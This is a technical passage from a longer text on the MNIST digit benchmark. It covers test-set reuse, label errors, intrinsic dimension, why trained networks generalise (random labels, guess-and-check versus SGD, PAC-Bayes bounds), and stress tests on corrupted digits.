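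Yadav and Bottou conclude that "testing set rot" exists but is far milder than people feared. Even that may overstate the effect of reusing the test set. The nearest-neighbour method has almost nothing to adjust except the number of neighbours, so it could hardly have been tuned to the test set, yet its error rose by nearly as many points as LeNet-5's. The usual 10,000 images may just be a little easier than the rest. They include digits from only 48 Census employees, and if those employees happened to write neatly, every classifier would look slightly better than it is.

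The rankings held partly because paired comparisons survive reuse of the test set much better than error rates do. A standard correction for making $K$ comparisons divides the permitted 5% chance of a wrong verdict by $K$. Under this correction, the difference between 200 and 170 mistakes remains significant even as one of 4,545 comparisons. But after only 50 experiments, the first classifier's error rate has a margin of 0.5 points, which is enough to hide that difference. Hardt and Recht give two further reasons. In practice, classifiers tend to misclassify the same images, so trying many of them is less like taking many independent chances. Researchers also mostly care whether a result beats the previous best, so a failed attempt gives them little information about the test set.

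Anyone training a network today can avoid most of the problem by setting aside some of the 60,000 training images, making all choices on those, and using the test set once at the end. Keysers praises one group for doing this, and he went further with his own bending method, taking all its settings from experiments on the postal digits. The 50,000 recovered digits are also freely available, and testing on them gives a margin of about 0.09 points for a 1% error, less than half the usual margin.

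### Wrong labels and unreadable digits

A test score measures agreement with the labels, and some of the labels are wrong. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, looked for such errors in ten widely used datasets. For MNIST, they trained a small convolutional network and used its probabilities to pick the 100 test images whose labels looked most doubtful. They showed each image to five paid online workers, together with its label and the alternative the network predicted. The researchers counted a label as an error if fewer than three workers agreed with it.

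Workers did not accept the label for 15 of the 100 images the network had flagged. Those 15 are 0.15% of the test set, the lowest rate of the ten datasets. For 10 of them, a majority chose the digit the network predicted. For 3, a majority saw neither digit, and for the last 2 there was no majority. The workers accepted the other 85 labels, so a network's disagreement with a label is weak evidence against it. Nobody checked the remaining 9,900 images, so 15 is best read as a minimum.

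These few labels matter at the top of the rankings. An and colleagues' best ensemble made 9 mistakes, so it must have agreed with at least 6 of the 15 labels that the workers rejected. It may have picked up some trace of what the writer meant that the workers missed, but luck seems at least as likely, because An and colleagues chose the ensemble by its test score. Keysers had already noticed the problem in an image labeled 9 that looked to him more like a 4. He would have preferred a classifier that called it a 4, even though the test would count that as a mistake.

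He also found some images that could be either of two digits, such as 3 or 5, or 4 or 9. No classifier can be sure of getting such images right, because the picture doesn't show which digit was meant. So the Bayes error, which is the lowest average error rate any rule could reach over the data distribution, must be above zero.

Knowing how often people misread the digits would help in judging a network's error rate, but human error has been poorly measured. The usual figure is about 0.2%. Keysers traces it to Simard, Le Cun and Denker's *Efficient Pattern Recognition Using a New Transformation Distance*, which appeared in 1993, before MNIST existed, and he notes that nobody had measured human error on the whole test set. Setterqvist and colleagues also quote 0.2% for MNIST, but they cite the same 1993 paper for a human error of more than 1.5% on NIST's digits. They give more than 1.3% for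 the digits of EMNIST, a larger collection made from the same NIST source. The gap could come from the images or from how carefully people looked. Claims that a network reads digits better than people are hard to judge because they depend on which human error rate is used.

### Where the differences stop meaning anything

A good single network now typically makes about 30 mistakes. If there are 30 images that only one of two such networks gets right, the better network must get at least 20 of them right for a convincing result. That gives it a lead of ten mistakes, or 0.1 percentage points. According to Keysers, LeNet-5's designers also used 0.1 points as a rule of thumb. A smaller lead can be real if the networks make nearly the same mistakes, but if each network was trained only once, the seed or the final epoch could easily account for it.

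The labels also become a problem at around 99.8%. A network at that level makes 20 mistakes, and the workers rejected at least 15 labels, so much of any further improvement would come from matching labels that people dispute. This makes 99.8% a reasonable practical ceiling. The difference between the 99.87% that Wagstaff gives as the record and An and colleagues' 99.91% is four images, too few to show which would read new digits better.

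In 2006, Keysers suspected that further progress might be mostly chance and adaptation to the test set. The best single classifier he listed had an error of 0.42%. His suspicion was premature, since the three voting networks in the table later reached 0.24% and were also the best on the recovered digits. It is much harder to dismiss for errors below about 0.2%.

Making 100 mistakes is a strong result for an ordinary network with 100,000 learned parameters, and none of this casts much doubt on it. If the network's maker chose it without using the test set, its error rate on more digits of the same kind is close to 1%, and is unlikely to be above 1.5% even after allowing for the harder recovered digits.

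A test score is an average over a particular mix of images, so it depends on that mix. Setterqvist and colleagues divided MNIST's 70,000 images differently, with exactly 6,000 training images of each digit. Their test set therefore had 1,877 ones and only 313 fives, compared with 1,135 and 892 in the usual one. Plain nearest-neighbour classification has an error of 3.09% on the usual test set and 2.66% on theirs. The method and most of the training images were the same, so the easier mix of digits probably explains most of the improvement.

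The kinds of mistakes can matter more than their number. *Random errors are not necessarily politically neutral* (2020), a study of errors in reading Australian ballot papers, notes that some pairs of digits, such as 1 and 7, are easier to confuse than others. It also warns against applying MNIST's best error rate, which it gives as 0.18%, to ballots, because MNIST is carefully prepared and voters don't always keep their digits inside the boxes. The study's own digit error rate is 0.89%.

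Rare images can escape the test even when they come from the right distribution. If one digit in 20,000 has some unusual feature, the chance that a test set of 10,000 contains none is

$$\left(1 - \frac{1}{20{,}000}\right)^{10{,}000} \approx e^{-0.5} \approx 0.61$$

If no digit in the test set has a particular feature, a network could get every digit with that feature wrong without lowering its score. For MNIST's test set of 10,000 images to have a 95% chance of including even one example, the feature has to occur in about 3 digits out of 10,000.

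## How little of the input space the images cover

Besides the rare digits that a test set can miss, the input space contains every image that the data distribution would never produce. Its total size is easy to calculate. Each of the 784 pixels can take 256 values, whatever the other pixels are. One pixel therefore allows 256 images, two allow 256 × 256, and the whole frame allows

$$256^{784} = 2^{6272} \approx 1.15 \times 10^{1888}$$

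The number of possible images has 1,889 digits. *OMNIINPUT* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) compares it with the number of atoms in the universe, about $10^{81}$. A computer for every atom, each checking a billion images per second since the Big Bang, would have covered fewer than $10^{108}$ images.

The share that MNIST's 70,000 images make up is

$$\frac{70{,}000}{1.15 \times 10^{1888}} \approx 6 \times 10^{-1884}$$

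Written as a decimal, the fraction of possible images that MNIST contains has 1,883 zeros between the point and the first nonzero digit, a 6. A dataset with a billion times as many images would remove only nine of those zeros.

Nearly all the other images look like television static. The chance that a random image is blank outside some 20 by 20 box, as MNIST digits are, is about 1 in $10^{923}$. Almost all the images that meet this condition still contain static inside the box.

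The number of images that show a readable digit is still enormous. Setting each of the 384 or more blank pixels in one MNIST digit to any value from 0 to 9, a grey so faint that most people would not notice it, gives at least $10^{384}$ different images of the same digit. Almost none of them could have come from MNIST's own processing, which leaves the area outside the box at exactly zero.

### Counting the functions that fit the labels

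We can count both the images and the possible functions in a smaller input space, such as images of 5 by 5 pixels, each either black or white. There are $2^{25}$ = 33,554,432 such images, few enough for a laptop to list. If a classifier outputs 0 or 1 for each image, its learned function is a list of 33,554,432 outputs. There are $2^{33{,}554{,}432}$ possible lists, a number with about ten million digits.

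Now somebody labels $k$ of the images, and we keep only the functions that agree with all $k$ labels. Each label fixes one answer in the list, which halves the number of functions. The other answers can be anything, so the number that remain is

$$2^{33{,}554{,}432 - k}$$

A million labels reduce the exponent to 32,554,432. If all but two images have labels, four functions remain, because each of the last two outputs can be 0 or 1. For any unlabelled image, half of the remaining functions output 0 and the other half output 1. Two of these functions picked at random will disagree on about half of the unlabelled images, even though both fit every label.

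MNIST has ten possible answers, so each label divides the number of functions by ten. The number that classify all 60,000 training images correctly is

$$10^{\,256^{784} - 60{,}000}$$

If we also require the right answer on all 10,000 test images, we subtract 70,000 instead of 60,000 from an exponent that has 1,889 digits. A perfect score on both sets therefore leaves the labels of almost all possible images undetermined. For any image outside MNIST, one tenth of the remaining functions assign it the label 0, one tenth assign it the label 1, and so on.

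No actual network can compute all of these functions. If each of the 101,770 parameters in the MLP with 128 hidden units is a 32-bit number, there are $2^{3{,}256{,}640}$ possible settings, so the network can compute at most about $10^{980{,}346}$ functions. That is a tiny fraction of the total, but the training data still doesn't determine a single function. For example, it doesn't determine the weights on pixels that are blank in every training image.

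### What the count does not prove

Ordinary networks that fit the training images routinely get at least 9,900 of the 10,000 test images right. A function picked at random from all those that fit the training images would get about 1,000 right, and its chance of getting at least 9,900 right is below 1 in $10^{9{,}600}$. Training therefore can't be anything like a random pick from these functions. Most of them are useless on new digits, but that doesn't mean a trained network probably will be too.

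Gyges, in *Counting Arguments and AI*, compares arguments of this type with the creationist claim that working proteins are too rare to have arisen by chance. That claim treats evolution as a random draw and ignores how similar working proteins are to each other. The proteins for seeing red and green are about 96% alike, so evolution could get one by modifying the other.

Gyges makes the same objection to a common use of the no-free-lunch theorems. These theorems prove that any two optimisation algorithms perform equally well when averaged over all possible problems. They are correct, but most of those problems have no pattern, and nobody wants to solve them.

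Both objections apply to MNIST. Training favours some functions over others that fit equally well, for reasons that need a separate explanation. The digits are also clustered in the input space. The nearest-neighbour method got 96.7% of the test digits right, which it could not have done if they were unlike the training digits.

The size of the input space is also a poor guide to how hard a task is. Doubling the height and width of every MNIST image would raise the number of possible images from about $10^{1888}$ to $10^{7552}$, but the digits would be no harder to read. The margin of error of a test score wouldn't change either, since it depends on how many test images we draw from the distribution.

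Pope, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning*, trained networks on artificial pictures of two breeds of dog. An image generator produced the pictures from a list of numbers, and the researchers controlled how many of those numbers could vary, and so how many ways the pictures could differ. When they enlarged the pictures from 16 by 16 pixels up to 256 by 256 and kept the variation the same, a network needed about as many training examples as before to reach a given test error. It needed more examples when they kept the size fixed and let more numbers vary, from 16 up to 128.

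### Intrinsic dimension

A dataset's intrinsic dimension is the number of variables needed to describe how its images differ. A standard example is a set of 698 pictures of one sculpted face, each with 64 by 64 pixels. The camera's position varies in two ways and the lighting in one, so three numbers determine all 4,096 pixels. The pictures lie on a curved three-dimensional surface, called a manifold, inside a 4,096-dimensional space.

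Nobody has a list of the variables behind handwriting, so researchers estimate how many there are from the distances between images. As the radius around a point increases, the number of neighbours within it grows faster in higher dimensions. Doubling the radius gives about twice as many neighbours on a line, four times as many on a plane, and $2^d$ times as many in $d$ dimensions.

Facco, d'Errico and colleagues (2017), in *Estimating the intrinsic dimension of datasets by a minimal neighborhood information*, need only the distances $r_1$ and $r_2$ from each image to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. Suppose the images near a given one are spread evenly over a $d$-dimensional surface. The nearest neighbour is then equally likely to be anywhere within the distance $r_2$. A ball with a radius of $r_2/m$ takes up a share $(1/m)^d$ of that volume, so

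$$P\left(\frac{r_2}{r_1} > m\right) = m^{-d}$$

Half of all images should therefore have a ratio above $2^{1/d}$, which is 1.41 in two dimensions, 1.055 in 13 and 1.005 in 150. So if the second neighbour is typically 5.5% further away than the first, the estimated dimension is about 13. Facco and colleagues fit $d$ to all the ratios except the largest tenth. Images can be more crowded in some places than in others, as long as the density around each image is roughly constant out to its second neighbour.

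Pope and colleagues use an older formula with $k$ neighbours. If $T_j(x_i)$ is the distance from image $x_i$ to its $j$-th nearest neighbour, and there are $n$ images, the estimate is

$$\hat d = \left[\frac{1}{n(k-1)} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \sum_{j=1}^{k-1} \ln \frac{T_k(x_i)}{T_j(x_i)}\right]^{-1}$$

Suppose an image has neighbours at distances of 8.0, 8.6 and 9.0. The two logarithms are ln(9.0/8.0) = 0.118 and ln(9.0/8.6) = 0.045. Their average is 0.082, and one divided by that is about 12. A single image gives a very rough estimate, so the formula averages the logarithms over all images before taking the reciprocal.

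### Estimates for MNIST

The published figures for MNIST range from 7 to 706.

| Images | Method | Estimate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| All digits | 3, 5, 10 and 20 nearest neighbours | 7, 11, 12 and 13 | Pope and colleagues |
| Only 2s | Two nearest neighbours | 13.4 | Facco and colleagues |
| Only 1s | Eight methods | 7.9 to 84.7 | Bi and Lafaye De Micheaux |
| Each digit separately | Four nearest-neighbour methods | 13 to 31 | Ong and colleagues |
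| All digits | Local PCA | 38 | Stanczuk and colleagues |
| Each digit separately | Diffusion model | 66 (for 1s) to 152 (for 9s) | Stanczuk and colleagues |
| All digits | Probabilistic PCA | 706 | Stanczuk and colleagues |

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the straight directions in which the data vary most. Probabilistic PCA does this for the whole dataset, and local PCA does it for small neighbourhoods. Stanczuk, Deveney and colleagues (2022), in *Your diffusion model secretly knows the dimension of the data manifold*, show why the figure of 706 is not credible. They tested probabilistic PCA on a single curve that winds through 100 dimensions. One number specifies a position on the curve, but the method estimated 98 dimensions because the curve bends in almost every direction.

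Their own method uses a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise from images. Adding a little noise to a digit moves it off the surface, and the network's correction points almost straight back. The researchers collect the corrections for many noisy copies of a digit and count the directions in which these corrections hardly ever point, which are the directions along the surface.

Neighbour methods tend to underestimate the dimension when it is high, because the number of images they need grows exponentially with it. Stanczuk and colleagues made artificial images that varied in exactly 100 ways. The formula Pope and colleagues use gave estimates between 34 and 40, and the diffusion method gave 98 and 100. *A Universal Nearest-Neighbor Estimator for Intrinsic Dimensionality* (Ong, Bobrowski and colleagues, 2026) reports the same tendency on spheres of 10 to 40 dimensions. Its correction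 raises the estimates for MNIST digits, but they remain well below 152.

Noise has the opposite effect, because an estimate based on very close neighbours may count tiny irregularities in the ink as extra dimensions. Similarly, a sheet of paper looks two-dimensional from across a room but has visible thickness under a microscope. Facco and colleagues varied the distance between neighbours by taking random subsets from a set of 1,032 handwritten 2s. The estimate was stable at 13.4 for subsets of 300 to 500 images. It was higher for the full set, which they attribute to noise.

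Using a wider neighbourhood reduces the effect of noise, but the surface may then curve too much for the formulas, which assume it is nearly flat. Bi and Lafaye De Micheaux (2025) call this a dilemma in *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators*. Of the two methods they rate best overall, one estimated the dimension of the 1s at 84.7 and the other at 13.0. They attribute the higher estimate to many small variations, which add up over so many pixels.

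Two of the teams checked their estimates with autoencoders, networks that compress each image to a short list of numbers and rebuild it from those. If the list is too short, the rebuilt images should be poor. Ong and colleagues found that using more numbers than they had estimated did not improve the images, but they tried only 13 to 31. Stanczuk and colleagues found that the error was still falling steeply at 38 numbers and levelled off near 152. This suggests that the lowest estimates miss some real variation, although 152 is the highest value Stanczuk and colleagues found for any digit.

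Another, simpler cause of the spread is that the digits don't all vary in the same number of ways. A 1, for example, has fewer parts that can change than a 9. *A Geometric View of Data Complexity* (2024) defines dimension as a local property that can differ from image to image. Ong and colleagues say that MNIST's true dimension is unknown. A range from about a dozen to 150 seems reasonable, depending on how much of the small variation we count as handwriting.

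All of these values are far below 784, but a low dimension doesn't by itself explain why 60,000 images are enough. A grid with three positions along each of 13 dimensions has about 1.6 million points, or 27 for every training image. Pope and colleagues also compared pairs of classes from MNIST and three other image collections. The collections with higher estimated dimensions generally needed more training examples, but there were exceptions, so other properties of the images must matter too.

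### Four regions of the input space

If the digits lie near a surface of 13 to 150 dimensions, more than 600 independent directions lead away from it. The training images contain little information about what a network should output for images far from that surface. It helps to divide the input space into four regions by how an image differs from the training digits.

| Region | Example | Correct answer | Does the test set sample it? |
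|---|---|---|---|
| New digits of the same kind | A 4 by a new writer from the same two groups, scanned and centred in the same way | 4 | Yes |
| Altered digits | A tilted 4, or one drawn with a finger on a phone | 4 | No |
| Slightly perturbed digits | An MNIST 4 with small changes to its pixels, chosen to mislead the network | 4 | No |
| Images that are not digits | Static, a blank image or a shoe | None of the ten | No |

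In *Gradient-based Wang-Landau Algorithm*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) make a similar division and add that unrecognisable images vastly outnumber the rest, even among images for which a network gives the same outputs as it does for real digits. The borders between the groups are not sharp. For example, no exact angle separates a 4 tilted by two degrees, which could easily have come from an MNIST writer, from one tilted by 60 degrees, which almost certainly could not.

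An altered digit's pixel values can differ from those of every training image by a total of thousands, and the digit can still be easy to read. A perturbed digit may be almost identical to a training image but can differ from it in a way that handwriting never does. Accuracy has no meaning for images that are not digits, and the best a network can do is assign them low confidence.

A good result in one region of the input space doesn't guarantee a good result in another. In *OMNIINPUT*, Liu and colleagues trained networks to tell 1s from 0s. An MLP had a test accuracy of 99.95%, compared with 97.87% for a convolutional network. The researchers then replaced the 0s with cursive Japanese characters and measured how well each network's scores separated the 1s from the characters, where 100 means perfect separation. The convolutional network scored higher on this measure, 93.9 against 92.0, reversing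 the order of the test accuracies. These were individual networks, so the reversal is only weak evidence about the two designs in general.

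## Why networks that fit the training digits usually get new ones right

A network can compute an enormous number of functions that fit the training labels, and most of them would get about nine in ten new digits wrong. Training nevertheless tends to find one that gets 99% right. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) showed in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* that networks can also fit randomly assigned labels. The reason for their accuracy therefore can't be that they are able to learn only sensible rules, which would probably work on new digits if they fitted 60,000 training digits.

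### Networks can also fit random labels

The main experiment in "Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization" used CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, with 50,000 training images. The researchers trained several networks on it, then replaced every training label with a random class and trained the same designs again with the same settings. The random labels have nothing to do with the photographs, so a network can fit them only by memorising them.

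| Network | Training accuracy, true labels | Test accuracy, true labels | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception (a CNN) | 100% | 85.75% | 100% | 9.78% |
| AlexNet (a CNN) | 100% | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| MLP, three layers of 512 units | 100% | 52.39% | 100% | 10.48% |

The networks memorised the random labels almost perfectly, and this took only a few times as long as learning the true ones. They did no better than guessing on new photographs. When Zhang and colleagues randomised only some of the labels, the networks still fitted every label, and the test error rose steadily with the share of random labels. The networks must have learned the pattern that remained in the labels and memorised the rest.

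Zhang and colleagues didn't run this on MNIST, but they proved that a ReLU network with $2n + d$ parameters can fit any labels whatsoever on $n$ different images of $d$ pixels. For MNIST's training set that is 2 × 60,000 + 784 = 120,784 parameters, less than a fifth more than the MLP with 128 hidden units has. (The proof shows that suitable weights exist, not that training would find them.)

This was hard to reconcile with the standard theory of the time, which explained success on new data by limits on what a model can fit. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) explains why such limits can't account for the results. If training could reach only simple functions, random labels would cause many errors on the training images. Instead, nearly all the errors appear on the test images. Techniques that discourage overfitting don't explain the results either. The Inception network reached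 85.75% accuracy on the true labels without augmentation or a penalty on large weights, compared with 89.05% with both.

Something must therefore steer a network toward functions that work on new images when the labels do follow a pattern. This is its inductive bias, the tendency of an architecture and training method to produce some functions rather than others that fit the same data. A nearest-neighbour classifier's bias is obvious, since it copies the label of the most similar training image. A neural network's bias is harder to identify. It may come from the architecture, if most weights that fit the training digits also classify new ones well, or from gradient descent, if training finds weights that do so better than most.

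### The case for the architecture

Many different weights can compute the same function. Suppose a hidden unit in our MLP has a constant so negative that its sum stays below zero for every possible image. The unit always outputs zero, so its ten outgoing weights can take any values without affecting the answer. A function that needs only 40 of the 128 hidden units can leave the other 88 idle, so more settings of the weights should compute it than compute a function that needs all 128. If we draw weights at random, we should therefore get simple functions more often than complicated ones.

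Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, prove a version of this. They consider a network of width $W$ and depth $D$, drawn at random from all those that fit $n$ training examples, when a smaller network of width $w$ and depth $d$ would explain the data. With high probability, its error rate on new examples is at most about

$$\frac{w\,d\,W\,D}{n}$$

multiplied by a constant and some logarithms. The number of parameters grows with the square of $W$, but the bound grows only in proportion to $W$, so an unnecessarily wide network costs relatively little. The theorem explains how random weights could generalise, but it's too loose to give a useful number for MNIST. If 32 hidden units could explain the digits, the formula gives 0.07 for our MLP, and the omitted factors would almost certainly push that above 1.

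Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) tested the idea on real digits in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (SGD, or stochastic gradient descent, is the usual name for training in minibatches). They labelled MNIST digits as even or odd and trained an MLP on 10,000 of them until it got every one right. They did this a million times from different random starts and recorded how each network labelled the same 100 test images. There are $2^{100}$ ways, or about $10^{30}$, to label 100 images as even or odd.

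They then estimated how often random weights that fit the training images would produce each labelling. Drawing weights until some fitted 10,000 images would take far too long, so they used a Gaussian process, a mathematical model that matches a random network exactly only when the network's layers are infinitely wide.

The two methods gave very similar results, with an average error of 1.88% for SGD and 1.61% for the random weights. The same few tens of labellings accounted for 90% of the results in both cases. If all labellings were equally likely, the chance of making three or fewer mistakes on the 100 images would be about 1 in $10^{25}$.

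The small number of labellings is less surprising given that Mingard and colleagues also found that networks misclassified some of the 100 images far more often than others. If only six images were ever in doubt, there would be only 64 possible labellings. But the probability of each labelling was also very similar under SGD and random weights, which is good evidence that the two share much of their bias. The main weakness of this evidence is that the probabilities for random weights came from an approximation instead of actual networks.

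*Loss Landscapes are All You Need* (Chiang, Ni and colleagues, 2023) describes a "guess-and-check" method that finds networks without using gradients. It fills a network with random weights, tests it on the training images, and starts again if the network gets any wrong. With small training sets, the networks it found were about as accurate on test images as those trained with SGD. This happened even though networks can fit the training data and still fail on new data. In a toy example, Chiang and colleagues deliberately trained networks to fit 11 training examples and fail on five test examples.

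In *Neural Redshift*, Teney, Nicolicioiu and colleagues (2024) attribute the result to the architecture, because networks with random weights mostly compute simple functions. They reproduced the result with a different loss function, but not when they replaced the MLP with an architecture they designed to have no preference for simple functions.

Guess-and-check quickly becomes impractical as the training set grows. Coin tosses would label 16 images in two classes correctly once in 65,536 attempts, and 32 images once in about 4.3 billion. Networks may do better than coin tosses, but the number of attempts needed still grows exponentially, so the experiments cover only tiny training sets.

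### The case for the optimiser

Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, repeated the comparison and found that Chiang and colleagues had lowered SGD's accuracy by starting it from larger weights than people normally use. They trained 2,000 versions of LeNet to tell 0s from 7s, with only 16 training images. Guess-and-check networks averaged 82.8% test accuracy. SGD reached 83.6% when it started from weights between −1 and 1, as in the earlier experiments, and 96.3% when it started from the usual smaller weights.

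Large starting weights produce large logits, so as soon as the network classifies the training images correctly, it gives the right answers probabilities close to 1. The gradients of the loss are then almost zero, and training practically stops. With smaller starting weights, training continues and moves the decision boundary (where the network's answer changes from one digit to the other) further from the training images. Guess-and-check doesn't benefit from smaller weights, because in these networks shrinking all of a layer's weights shrinks every logit by the same factor and leaves the answers unchanged.

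Peleg and Hein also started SGD from guess-and-check networks that already fitted the 16 images. Further training improved the test accuracy of almost all of them. Wider networks did better with SGD but not with guess-and-check, which is hard to explain if the architecture alone determines how well a network classifies new digits. More layers tended to lower test accuracy with both methods, and Peleg and Hein attribute that effect to the architecture.

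The theoretical result for depth is different. In *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, Alexander, Slutzky and colleagues (2025) study matrix factorisation, a simplified model of a neural network, and prove that guess-and-check gets worse as the model gets wider and better as it gets deeper. So the effect of depth probably depends on the problem.

Peleg and Hein used at most 32 training images and Mingard and colleagues used 10,000, which might explain why they disagree. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) tested this in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, with all ten digits and up to 600 images. Every weight in their networks was either −1 or 1, so their smallest network had $2^{75{,}958}$ possible settings. They estimated how many of the settings that fit the training images have each level of test accuracy. Their method, the Wang–Landau algorithm from physics, changes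 a few weights at a time and favours accuracies it has rarely visited, so it reaches settings that random guessing would almost never find. One run with 600 images took about 300 hours.

The table gives test accuracies, with the results of Pakman and colleagues for their smallest network.

| Experiment | Training images | Random weights that fit | Gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peleg and Hein, 0 or 7 | 16 | 82.8% | 96.3% |
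| Pakman and colleagues, ten digits | 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% |
| Pakman and colleagues, ten digits | 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% |
| Pakman and colleagues, ten digits | 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% |
| Mingard and colleagues, even or odd | 10,000 | 98.4% (approximation) | 98.1% |

In Pakman and colleagues' experiments, the advantage of gradient descent shrinks from 30 points to 13.5 as the training set grows. They conclude that the optimiser matters less and the architecture matters more as the amount of data increases.

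That fits the overall pattern, but the gap in accuracy has to shrink as both methods approach 100%. Networks with random weights make 1.7 times as many mistakes as networks trained by gradient descent with 30 training images, and 2.2 times as many with 600. Those figures are for gradient descent that uses all the training images at each step. With minibatches, the ratio instead falls from 1.6 to 1.4 over the same range. These numbers don't clearly show that the optimiser's contribution disappears as training images are added, and 600 images are only 1% of MNIST's training set.

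The architecture clearly contributes much of the accuracy on new digits, since networks with random weights that fit 600 training digits classify three quarters of new ones correctly. Gradient descent improves accuracy substantially when the training set is small. How much it adds with all 60,000 digits is unknown, because the only comparison near that scale relies on an approximation.

### PAC-Bayes bounds

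If random weights fit the training labels unusually easily, we can also put a limit on the error on new images. PAC-Bayes bounds do this (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct"). They start from a prior $P$, a distribution over weights that we fix before seeing the data. After training, we choose a second distribution $Q$ that fits the data. The bound depends on how far $Q$ has moved from $P$, measured by a quantity called the KL divergence. If every network drawn from $Q$ gets all $n$ training images right, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ their average error $e$ on new images satisfies

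$$e \le 1 - \exp\left(-\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P) + \ln(2\sqrt{n}/\delta)}{n}\right)$$

For guess-and-check, the KL divergence is simply $\ln(1/p)$, where $p$ is the chance that one random draw fits the data. Suppose there are 10,000 training images in two classes, and $p$ is 1 in $10^{217}$ (an invented number). The KL divergence is then about 500. For 95% certainty, the other term is $\ln(200/0.05)$, or 8.3, so

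$$e \le 1 - \exp\left(-\frac{500 + 8.3}{10{,}000}\right) \approx 0.05$$

A 1 in $10^{217}$ chance that a guess fits the training labels is enough to guarantee an error of at most 5% on new digits. Coin tosses would fit the same labels only once in $10^{3010}$ attempts. Pakman and colleagues explain the guarantee by counting guesses. If each guess fits with probability $p$, it takes about $1/p$ guesses to find one that fits, so the method has in effect chosen from only that many functions, however many the network could compute.

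The formula also shows why random labels are different. There are $10^n$ ways to label $n$ images with ten classes, and the chances of a random network producing each of them add up to 1. For a typical random labelling, $p$ is therefore around $10^{-n}$ or smaller, which makes the bound at least 90%, the error rate of guessing. Zhang and colleagues measured an error rate close to this.

Nobody can measure $p$ directly for the full training set, so practical bounds usually start from a trained network and let $Q$ be a distribution over weights close to the trained ones. Dziugaite and Roy (2017), in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds*, did this for networks that separated the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9. For one network, the bound on the error was about 16%, and the measured test error was about 3%. Later bounds on MNIST came much closer to the measured error, partly because researchers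 used some of the training images to choose the prior.

These bounds don't need a test set, and they help explain why fitting the training data can be enough to get new digits right. But the 10,000 test images give a much more precise estimate of how accurately a particular MNIST network classifies new digits.

### Do separately trained networks agree?

If two networks each get 99% of the test digits right, they must give the same answer on at least 98% of them, since each gets only 1% wrong. Accuracy on the training images alone doesn't guarantee any agreement on new ones.

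Attri and Guth (October 2026) examined this in *Memorization in image classification*, using CIFAR-10 rather than MNIST. They trained 20 convolutional networks on the true labels, 20 on one fixed set of random labels, and 20 on images made of random pixels. Within each group, the networks differed only in their starting weights.

They measured disagreement by comparing the probabilities that the networks gave to each class. If $p_m$ is the list of probabilities from network $m$, $\bar p$ is the average list, and $H$ is the entropy (a measure of how spread out the probabilities are), then for $M$ networks

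$$\text{disagreement} = H(\bar p) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H(p_m)$$

The disagreement measure distinguishes cases where networks spread their probability over the same digits from cases where they give conflicting answers. Suppose two networks classify an ambiguous digit. If both give 50% to 4 and 50% to 9, their average has the same entropy as each network's own output, so the disagreement is zero. If one gives 100% to 4 and the other gives 100% to 9, the average is again half and half, but each network's own entropy is zero. The disagreement is then $\ln 2$, the highest possible for two networks.

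The networks trained on true labels disagreed little with each other on either the training or the test images. Those trained on random labels came to agree almost perfectly on the training images, but on the test images they disagreed more and more as training went on, and became more confident in their predictions. Their test accuracy stayed near chance.

A nearest-neighbour classifier trained on random labels would give the same answer to a new image every time, because the closest training image never changes. The networks that memorised the labels would also have agreed with each other if they had all compared images in the same way and copied the nearest label, but their different starting weights led them to different functions.

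Attri and Guth suggest that networks may not use any inductive bias when they memorise. That seems too strong, because the networks trained with random labels disagreed somewhat less than independent guesses would have. The disagreement closely matched independent guessing only with random pixels. Maennel, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2020), in *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?*, also found that networks trained with random labels pick up properties of the images, which can help them learn a later task faster.

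In all of these experiments, the new images came from the same source as the training images. Mingard and colleagues treated two networks as computing the same function if they gave the same labels to the training images and 100 test images, even if they differed on every other input. PAC-Bayes bounds likewise limit the average error over the data distribution, which isn't affected by images that the distribution never produces.

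This leaves some things open, such as the weights on pixels that are blank in every training image. These weights don't affect whether a random draw fits the training data, so guess-and-check leaves them just as random as gradient descent does.

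## Testing on altered digits, new handwriting and misleading cues

To find out how a network treats digits from outside its data distribution, we have to test it on some. The usual procedure keeps the trained weights fixed and changes one property of the test images, such as the position of the digits or the thickness of their strokes. The change must leave the digits readable, so that the labels still apply. If $T$ is the change, then

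$$\text{accuracy under } T = \frac{\text{number of test images with } f(T(x_i)) = y_i}{10{,}000}$$

A test on altered digits uses the same weights and the same digits as the ordinary test, so any difference in accuracy comes from the alteration. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues call such evaluations stress tests in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020).

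Stress tests are most useful for comparing networks with nearly equal test scores. In an invented example, two networks each make 80 mistakes on the standard test images. After we shift every digit by three pixels, one makes 200 mistakes and the other makes 2,000. The two learned functions must therefore differ on at least 1,800 of the shifted images, even though the networks had identical test scores.

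### Fifteen corruptions

In *MNIST-C*, Mu and Gilmer (2019) applied 15 changes, which they call corruptions, to the MNIST test images. Some add noise, blur or fog. Others draw dotted lines over the digit, swap light and dark in a vertical stripe, or keep only the outlines of the strokes. Mu and Gilmer started with 31 candidates, set each to a strength that lowered accuracy but left the digits readable, and then chose 15 that differed in appearance and in how they affected the networks.

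The table shows two of the six networks they tested, a simple CNN and a capsule network, whose units work in groups meant to represent the parts of an object. The last column shows the simple CNN after further training on all 31 corruptions except the one in that row.

| Corruption | Simple CNN | Capsule network | CNN trained on the other 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.22% | 99.39% | 99.06% |
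| Shear (slanting) | 97.68% | 98.37% | 96.87% |
| Brightness | 97.32% | 19.67% | 94.99% |
| Scale | 96.01% | 96.26% | 85.40% |
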